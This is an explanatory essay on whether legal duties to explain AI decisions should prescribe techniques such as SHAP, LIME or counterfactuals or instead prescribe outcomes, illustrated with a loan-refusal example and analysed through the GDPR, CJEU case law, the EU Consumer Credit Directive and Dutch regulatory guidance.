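# Should explanation requirements in AI regulation specify methods or outcomes?

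## What is the difference between requiring a method and requiring an outcome?

An explanation requirement is a legal duty to say how or why an AI system produced an output or a decision. American lenders have had to give reasons to the people they refuse since the 1970s. But many lenders, hospitals and public bodies now rely on models that learn patterns from past data, and these models' calculations can involve millions of numbers that no person chose. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, both include duties to explain. The United States has no general right to an explanation, but federal credit law requires specific reasons for a refusal, and Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the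 survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

An explanation requirement can name the technique a firm must use to produce the explanation, or it can state what the explanation must be or do and let the firm choose the technique. This choice affects what people are told, because different techniques can produce conflicting explanations of the same decision.

We can compare the options using one example. A bank scores loan applications with a model and refuses anyone below 580 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000 scores 540, so the bank refuses her. The law requires the bank to explain the refusal.

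### Four ways to write the duty

Each clause below would impose an explanation requirement on the bank, and each leaves it a different amount of room.

| Kind of rule | Sample clause | What the bank still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Method rule | "The lender shall calculate each input's contribution to the score using Shapley values." | Whom to compare the applicant with, how many inputs to report, the wording |
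| Content rule | "The lender shall state the four inputs that lowered the score most, in order." | How to work out which inputs those are |
| Outcome rule | "The lender shall give an explanation that reflects how the model reached the score and enables the applicant to contest the refusal." | The technique and the contents |
| Process rule | "The lender shall adopt a written plan for explaining refusals, test its explanations before use and every year after, and keep the results." | The technique, the contents, and what counts as good enough |

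The content rule doesn't specify the baseline against which an input "lowers" a score, so the bank needs a method before it can fill in the list. The method rule specifies the method but not what the explanation must tell the applicant, so a bank could comply by sending a page of decimals.

Real legislation mixes these kinds of requirement, often within one sentence, so it is usually safer to classify clauses than whole statutes. Article 86 of the AI Act, as Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) summarise it in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Clear and meaningful" specifies an outcome, and the rest specifies content. The EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms also combines the two. Platforms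 must disclose the main parameters of a ranking in a way that gives business users an "adequate understanding". *Towards an EU Regulatory Framework for AI Explainability* (2022), a note from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts this regulation among five EU laws and proposals that require some form of explanation, often in different terms. US credit law uses a different mixture, since it requires specific reasons and its official commentary describes two optional methods of selecting them.

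### The techniques a rule could name

A rule that requires a method can either specify a type of model or allow any model and specify a technique for explaining it afterwards.

An interpretable-by-design model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. Suppose the bank used a scorecard that adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 3 points for every £1,000 of debt. Anyone with the card and the application form could reproduce the score. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes such models as constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or respect what people already know about the field (for example, a credit score that can never fall when income rises). She declines to give one definition for every field. For data in tables, she often looks to sparsity, meaning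 few inputs, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. She also treats interpretability as a spectrum, which would matter to anyone writing it into a statute.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate technique produces afterward. Rudin describes it as a second model that is supposed to replicate most of what the first one does. Three such techniques come up repeatedly in debates about regulation.

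**SHAP** is a form of feature attribution, so it gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule for dividing credit or blame from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with the model's average score for a background set of reference applicants. Suppose that average is 620. Setting income to the applicant's £30,000, while debt varies as it does in the background set, lowers the average to 590. Setting only her debt lowers it from 620 to 600. Setting both gives her own score, 540.

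How much of the 80-point gap does income explain? If income goes in before debt, it accounts for 30 points and debt for the remaining 50. If debt goes in first, it accounts for 20 and income for 60. Nothing favours one order over the other, so SHAP averages them: income gets −45 and debt −35, which together make up the gap. With more inputs the principle is the same. An input's share is the average change it makes when it joins the inputs already in place, taken over every possible order of joining. In symbols, for input *i*:

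φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*

Here F is the full set of inputs, |F| is their number, and v(S) is the average score when the model has the applicant's true values only for the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. Ten inputs make 1,024 groups and thirty make more than a billion, so software usually approximates the result, which makes it less accurate.

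Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of sharing out a score by addition that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get nothing. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its share must not fall. This uniqueness is attractive to a lawmaker, who could hope that a clause requiring Shapley values would give every applicant one right answer.

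The proof, however, assumes a way of filling in the inputs that the calculation leaves out, and the background set supplies those values. In the scorecard example, the choice of background set can change the main reason for the refusal. For a model that only adds and subtracts, with inputs treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Compared with all recent applicants, who earn £32,000 and owe £6,000 on average, the applicant loses 4 points for income and 18 for debt. Compared with approved applicants, who earn £50,000 and owe £5,000 on average, she loses 40 points for income and 21 for debt. The main reason switches from debt to income, although the model, the applicant and the formula are unchanged. The sample method clause in the table would permit a letter giving either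 reason. Using an interpretable-by-design model therefore does not by itself determine which reason comes first.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by imitation at close range. It makes up thousands of altered versions of the applicant's file and runs each one through the model. It weights the results so that versions close to the real file count most, then fits a simple formula to them, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

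L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the bank's model f in the neighbourhood that π defines, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Speed was never the obstacle: in 2016 a laptop could explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered versions, in under three seconds.

The imitation only has to match the model near the case being explained. If the model's behaviour is far from linear even there, no weighted sum will fit it well, though Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can estimate and report the misfit. LIME also generates the altered versions at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different reasons. Sovrano and colleagues scored LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. These scores reflect the three researchers' reading of the literature and are meaningful only relative to the other techniques they scored. The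 two techniques are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and that with one particular choice of weights and penalty, its fitting procedure returns the Shapley values.

**Counterfactual explanations** state a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, without saying how much each input contributed to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that works. But whether £15,000 more income is a smaller change than £5,000 less debt depends on how one measures distance, and even a small change is little use to an applicant who could never make it. Wachter and colleagues therefore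 suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the single closest one.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the new figures, but it is harder to notice what the counterfactual leaves out. For example, an applicant who is told that £45,000 would have been enough does not learn that her debt counted against her.

### What counts as the outcome

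The sample outcome clause combined two requirements that are better kept separate. One concerns the explanation itself, which had to reflect how the model reached the score. The other concerns the explanation's effect on the applicant, who had to be able to contest the refusal.

Faithfulness, the property that lawyers and engineers discuss most, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually did. Sovrano and colleagues break it down into naming only inputs that influenced the output, leaving out none that did, and covering the model's full rationale. An explanation can match the model's answers without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions quite well. An explanation based on the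 second model would then wrongly give the defendant's race as the reason, although the original model did not use race in its calculation. Similarly, an explanation could wrongly attribute a loan decision to the applicant's neighbourhood when the loan model does not have that information.

Rudin also argues that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself, and the bank could use it in place of the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that perfect faithfulness is impossible, but conclude that an explanation should at least be faithful near the case it explains. An outcome rule can therefore require only a degree of faithfulness from post-hoc techniques, and someone has to set that degree.

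The other property is intelligibility, which depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a simple weighted sum is not interpretable when hundreds of inputs carry weight. Sovrano and colleagues observe that the law often uses a standard figure, such as the average customer, as its benchmark. It does not usually expect a bank to tailor its letter to each customer. The two properties are in tension, because any input the bank leaves out to make the letter readable may have affected the score.

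An explanation can be both faithful and clear and still fail to help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with pointing out in 2017 that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation for someone who cannot use it to contest, correct or object. Suppose the bank had recorded the applicant's income wrongly. A letter that reports "income: −45 points" would be faithful to the model and clear, but she could not discover the mistake from it because it omits the income figure the bank used. Contestability, which means having what one needs to challenge a decision, would require that figure and presumably also someone at the bank with the power to correct it. A counterfactual in the form that Wachter and colleagues propose would give her the figure if income were the input it varied, because it states both the value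 the decision rested on and the value that would have changed the decision. A bare list of SHAP or LIME weights would not include the figure, and no explanation technique can ensure that someone at the bank has the power to correct it.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which focuses on credit scoring, argues that consumers are owed a justification rather than a technical explanation. CERRE illustrates the difference with an algorithm that marks people down for the kind of browser or computer they use. Citing the browser may accurately explain a low score, but it doesn't justify it. The example also counts in favour of faithfulness, though. An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her browser has strong grounds for complaint, and a bank that only had to supply a justification would have an incentive to give her a different reason. An effect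 such as contestability therefore seems to require faithfulness, among other things.

Which effect a rule should aim at depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for an explanation given to the applicant: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. The loan officer also needs an explanation, to know when to distrust the score, and a supervisor needs one to judge whether the model treats thousands of applicants lawfully. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, while the engineers who investigate a crash need a detailed record of every subsystem, and neither could use the other's explanation.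 The paper also distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern how the system works overall. The applicant mostly needs local explanation, while the supervisor needs a good deal of global explanation.

Lawyers' expectations of human decision-makers are a useful check here. A group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, concluded that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

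- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different ones alike?

Feature attribution is designed to show the main factors in a decision, while counterfactuals show how changing a factor would affect it. Neither lets an applicant compare her case with similar ones, because she cannot see anyone else's file, though a supervisor can. A rule that requires one technique therefore also determines, perhaps unintentionally, which question the explanation will answer and whose purpose it will serve.

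### When each kind of rule works

Scholars of regulation have studied the same choice in meat plants, chemical works and railways. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based regulation intervenes when the firm acts, by prescribing equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation governs the output and leaves the steps to the firm. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, by making firms analyse their own risks and write their own rules for controlling them. Method, outcome and process rules for explanations correspond fairly closely to these three types. Content rules don't have their own stage. Coglianese and Lazer note that when a rule is meant to inform the public, the regulator can mandate either the means, such as a precise label, or the end, and a list of reasons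 that the bank must print is much like a label.

In their model, the choice of rule depends on two conditions. The first is how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time. If most firms work the same way and their technology is stable, the regulator can find a good technique once and prescribe it to everyone. If not, the prescription will suit some firms badly and discourage the search for something better. The second condition is how much it costs the government to measure the result. If measurement is cheap, a performance rule is viable and will generally cost less than a prescribed technique, because each firm can find its own cheapest way to comply.

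The case for management-based regulation is strongest where regulators can't easily measure the outcome and firms differ too much for one method to suit them all. For example, American meat inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses, and plants differed, so from 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each meat and poultry plant to identify its own hazards, set limits at the critical points and keep records. Such rules vary greatly in how much they demand. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. A process rule for explanations could likewise require firms to make plans without requiring them to follow through.

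*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) reports on a workshop of American regulators and researchers. Participants agreed that a performance standard works well when someone can measure and verify actual performance, and that it creates considerable uncertainty otherwise. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) identifies inadequate definition, measurement or monitoring as the main danger. The workshop participants also distinguished loose standards from tight ones. A loose standard might require a railway to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep the vegetation three feet from the track. "Clear and meaningful" is a loose standard. A tight standard for explanations might require that correcting the inputs named in the letter reverses the refusal in 95% of test cases. But a regulator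 that prescribes the test in enough detail ends up prescribing the technique too, which is why the participants preferred to think of design and performance standards as the ends of a spectrum.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, from standards, whose content an adjudicator supplies afterwards. Rules typically take more work to write. Standards tend to take more work to apply, both for the courts and for the people who must guess what they mean. Rules are therefore probably the better choice where the same situation comes up very often, as loan refusals do, because a rule is drafted once and spares people from guessing in each case. This distinction is separate from the one between methods and outcomes. The 95% test is an outcome requirement written as a rule, and "use an appropriate state-of-the-art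 technique" would be a method requirement written as a standard. People who complain that outcome requirements are vague are often objecting to loose wording, which a regulator can tighten without naming any technique.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think the two conditions clearly favour management for AI in general, because AI tools are too varied and change too fast for fixed design rules or uniform performance tests. They make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks such as braking, where a system that uses AI can take the same test as any other brake. A credit model also has a narrow task, and a supervisor can compare its predictions with who repaid. But an explanation requirement regulates the explanation, and explanations have no measure equivalent to a brake's stopping distance.

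All of this is theory supported by case studies. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature, asked colleagues and queried an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives. The conditions are still a reasonable place to start with the refused applicant. If every bank used a short scorecard and expected to go on using it, a method rule with a fixed background set would be easy to write and enforce. The more the banks' models differ, the weaker the case for a method rule becomes, and the more it matters whether a supervisor can tell a good explanation from a bad one. To judge whether explanations are faithful, the supervisor would at least need access to the model, and to judge whether they help applicants contest a decision, it would have to find out what happened to those who tried.

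## What must an explanation achieve under EU data protection and consumer credit law?

If the bank that refused the loan operated in the EU, the applicant could invoke the GDPR and, since 20 November 2026, a new directive on consumer credit. Neither law specifies a technique for producing explanations. Lawyers disagreed for more than eight years about whether the GDPR required firms to explain individual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the question in February 2025 by describing what an explanation has to achieve.

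### The wording of the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 13 requires the controller to give people certain information when it collects data from them, Article 14 covers data it gets from elsewhere, and Article 15 lets people request such information. All three articles, quoted in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), require a controller that uses automated decision-making to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person concerned.

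Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller can fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision.

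The GDPR's clearest statement of a right to explanation was in Recital 71, whose list of safeguards includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals give the reasons for a law and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties of their own. The binding text of Article 22(3) doesn't mention explanations.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

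In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an explanation should at least show how the model's inputs relate to its predictions, for example which inputs matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority.

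Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. A controller must provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so they concluded that Article 15 also covered only the general workings of the system. The drafting history supported their conclusion, because the European Parliament had wanted the binding article on automated decisions to require an explanation, but the final text mentions one only in the recital.

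Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the opposite view in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, and that it should at least enable her to use her rights. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining its individual decisions. A model usually gives the same output for the same inputs, so a full account of the system, such as a bank's scorecard, would also explain any applicant's result when combined with her data.

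On the narrow reading, the bank might have met its duty with a privacy notice stating that it scores applicants on income and debt. On Selbst and Powles's reading, the applicant could demand whatever she needed to contest the refusal. The two sides disagreed about what the information had to cover and what it had to let the applicant do, but neither read the GDPR as requiring a particular technique.

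### Who owes the explanation

Many lenders buy scores from an agency, so it can be unclear which company must explain a refusal. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment (2023) concerned OQ, a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method. It withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret, and pointed out that its customers made the lending decisions.

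A German court asked whether the score itself could be an automated decision under Article 22. The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score by automated means. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

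The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. The ruling puts the duty on the company that knows how the model works. The ruling doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the reliance counts as strong, so a bank that often lends to people with poor scores could argue that the ruling does not apply to the scores it buys.

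In SCHUFA, the CJEU also drew on Recital 71 to say that a national law authorising automated decisions must oblige controllers to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures". This requirement applies to calculating the score, not explaining it, and the Court named no procedure. In the same paragraph, the Court listed human intervention, expressing a view and challenging the decision as minimum safeguards, but it left out the explanation that Recital 71 lists beside them, so the older dispute over a right to explanation remained open.

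### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but it refused to tell her more, citing a trade secret.

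In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough. CK received nothing more, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. She went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. According to the expert, the agency had to disclose at least the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, it would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

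The information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment the operator relied on treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" had to contain, whether it had to enable CK to contest the decision and, given this discrepancy, whether she had to be able to verify the information.

The CJEU started with the wording of Article 15, which differs between the EU's languages. The French, Dutch and Portuguese versions stress that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The English "meaningful" can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It found "logic" similarly broad and noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

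The Court then considered context, citing the Article 12 requirement that information given under Article 15 be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Its decisive argument was based on the purpose of the right. The CJEU reasoned that, for automated decisions, the right's main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which they cannot do properly if they don't understand the reasons. Recital 71 supported this reading. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. This largely vindicates Selbst and Powles, who had interpreted "meaningful" by asking what the information was for.

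The controller must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the agency told CK about an equal weighting that led to a good score, but a different calculation led to the bad one, it has to explain the calculation behind the bad score. By the same reasoning, an explanation drawn from a second model would be open to challenge if that model used different inputs. But the Court did not say how close an approximation has to be, which matters to a bank that relies on SHAP or LIME.

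The Court said that a controller can't comply by handing over a complex mathematical formula, "such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's formula would not have been enough on its own, and the Court did not adopt the rest of the expert's list as a minimum. A controller also can't excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated to explain. The Court seems to object to complex formulas, not to all formulas. The two-line scorecard from the loan example is a formula too, but an applicant could follow it, so a bank might well comply by sending her the card and her figures.

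The English text of the judgment requires a description that lets the person understand which of her data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A press release is not binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment's reasoning, since a list of inputs would hardly explain the procedure and principles.

The CJEU gave a less satisfying answer to CK's wish to verify the explanation. It pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 lets people see their data and check that it is correct. If the bank had recorded the loan applicant's income wrongly, she could use this right to ask for the figure even if the explanation omitted it. But she could not use it to discover that the explanation described the wrong calculation. She would depend on an authority or a court with access to the model to check that.

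### Counterfactuals as an example

The Court suggested only one kind of explanation that might be sufficient, and it resembles a counterfactual. For profiling like CK's, it wrote, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". A counterfactual is not compulsory, because the Court presented it as one possibility among others ("inter alia"), and it does not guarantee compliance, because the Court said only that the national court "could" find it sufficient.

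Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, had made a similar suggestion with Chris Russell in 2017. Because they thought the law required so little, they proposed that firms go beyond their legal duties and give counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. Firms would do this for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had been involved. Part of their argument was that a firm can give such an explanation without teaching the applicant how the model works or revealing much that a competitor could use. They accepted that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works as a whole, and that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to detect bias.

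Whether a counterfactual meets the Court's standard depends on how much it covers. Suppose again that the bank uses the scorecard, which gives 2 points per £1,000 of income. The applicant could have closed the 40-point gap to 580 by earning £20,000 more. The bank could therefore truthfully write that it would have lent to her at an income of £50,000. That sentence leaves out her debt, so it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that she understand which of her data counted. A fuller letter would add that paying off her entire £12,000 debt would have raised her score by only 36 points, to 576, and that she would have reached 580 if she had also earned £2,000 more. Both letters are counterfactual explanations, but only the fuller one comes close to describing the principles the bank applied.

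A counterfactual may give an applicant grounds to challenge a decision even if the applicant could never act on it. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him. He learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. This didn't help him with his next application, but it exposed possible discrimination.

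*Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (Tilburg Law Review, 2026) criticises the gap the Court left over what counts as meaningful information, and looks to computer science and American standards bodies for concrete guidelines. The criticism is fair from a compliance department's point of view, because a bank can't tell from the judgment how many inputs to mention or how accurate an approximation must be. But the Court was answering questions about one credit agency under a law that covers every sector, and a list of requirements written for credit scores might not have worked for most other decisions.

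### Trade secrets

Under the Austrian data protection statute, people generally had no right of access if access would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. The court acknowledged that access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but Recital 63 states that the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information". National law also can't fix the outcome in advance, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

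A controller that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. The authority or court therefore has more information than the applicant and could notice that an explanation is unfaithful, but only if the applicant complains and the authority or court can find someone able to read the model.

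### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) sets out a separate explanation requirement for lenders. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass national laws that meet the directive's requirements, and must apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
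|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A decision based "solely" on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The lender |
| What the person can obtain | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | A "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision |
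| What she can do next | Obtain human intervention, express her view, contest the decision | Express her view, request a review of the assessment and the decision |

The biggest practical difference between the GDPR and the directive is what triggers the right to an explanation. Suppose a loan officer reads every file and regularly overrules the score. The decision is then probably not "solely" automated, in which case the GDPR gives the applicant no right to an explanation. Under the directive, she has that right as long as the score was part of the assessment. The directive's wording is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that divides debt by income. It also removes the incentive the GDPR gives lenders to add a person to the process to avoid explaining their decisions.

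The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, nevertheless doubts that the provision adds much. In its opinion on the Dutch implementing rules, *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026), it argued that SCHUFA had already brought automated creditworthiness assessments under the GDPR. It warned that two sets of similar rights in slightly different words could confuse lenders, and advised the government to delete the article or clarify how the two relate. That concern is reasonable, but SCHUFA dealt with scores that lenders rely on strongly. Deleting the article would remove the right from applicants whose lenders give a human real influence over the decision.

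Making the lender responsible could bring back the gap in legal protection that worried the Court in SCHUFA. A bank that buys a score often doesn't know how the agency calculated it, yet the directive requires the bank to explain the logic. Banks will presumably need contracts that require agencies to supply this information.

In other respects, the directive mixes outcome and content much as the GDPR does. "Clear and comprehensible" describes a result, while the logic, risks and effects are topics to cover. The same article also bars lenders from using data from social networks or sensitive categories of data such as health. A faithful explanation would expose a lender that broke these limits, but a merely comprehensible one might not. Article 18(8) doesn't repeat "actually applied", so national courts may have to decide whether it requires explanations to be faithful.

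*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that Article 18(8) governs credit scoring, rather than the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. The paper also warns that a lender could give a technically complete explanation that the consumer cannot use, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". The directive's review right offers some protection, since the consumer can still ask the lender to reconsider.

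Consumers also need to know that they can ask. Article 18(9) requires a lender that rejects an application to tell the consumer, where applicable, that it used automated processing and how to contest the decision. This requirement is worthwhile if the Dutch are typical. PPC Land reports that in a survey of 1,480 residents, which the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could demand human intervention in an automated decision.

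### What national authorities accept

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority opened for comment the most detailed official attempt to apply the Court's standard. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two explanations that an organisation must be able to give. The general explanation, usually provided before any decision, covers the categories of data and their overall weighting. The specific explanation, available on request, covers the data used in the person's own case, essential elements of the algorithm such as the weighting of factors and intermediate scores, and how the data relate to the decision.

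The draft turns the Court's outcome requirement into something closer to a rule about what an explanation must contain, and it leaves the technique open. According to PPC Land, it presents SHAP and LIME as ways to calculate weights, and counterfactuals as a way to show what would have changed the result, but treats none of them as sufficient on its own. The authority cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Organisations may therefore have to add information of their own, such as their choice of background set, which can change which factor ranks first.

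The authority is stricter about models that no technique can explain. Before an organisation deploys an opaque model, it must determine whether it will be able to explain the model's decisions. The draft doesn't prescribe a type of model, but an organisation that follows this rule might have to abandon some. The authority also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. In its example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the system reached it, so it fails the requirement to explain what the controller actually applied.

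The draft follows a 2024 Amsterdam District Court ruling that "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. The authority also rejects a letter that attributes a high score to "FEAT_1_V.0.1", preferring one that names the size of the requested loan as the most important factor. The second letter is easier to read, but unless the organisation adds more, it doesn't tell the applicant what size of loan would have been acceptable. The guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed on 26 May 2026. It would guide Dutch enforcement but would not bind courts.

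A much larger Dutch case provides less guidance on explanations than its size suggests. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* publicised the decision across the EU on 8 October. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that received the drivers' complaint, attributes the finding against Uber to "the complete absence of human intervention".

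The regulator fined Uber for breaching the prohibition in Article 22 and for failing to give drivers enough of the information about the automation that Article 13 requires. Neither notice describes a ruling on whether an explanation of a particular suspension was faithful or clear. Uber has appealed. A company spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Separately, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola went to court to request the logic of automated decisions about them under Article 15(1)(h), and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted their requests in April 2023.

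### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to face solely automated decisions with a list of the cases in which they are allowed. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The change mainly concerns when companies may automate decisions, and would not prescribe how they must explain them.

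In May, the Dutch parliament published a report on discussions with experts, who objected that omnibus laws are meant for technical adjustments and that several changes proposed in the Digital Omnibus went further, including those to the safeguards for automated decisions (Staten-Generaal, 2026). The member states agreed their joint position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until a new version is adopted.

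An amendment that narrowed Article 22 could still leave fewer people with a right to an explanation under the GDPR, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22. Borrowers would be less affected, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies under its own conditions.

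## What does the EU AI Act require, and who chooses the method?

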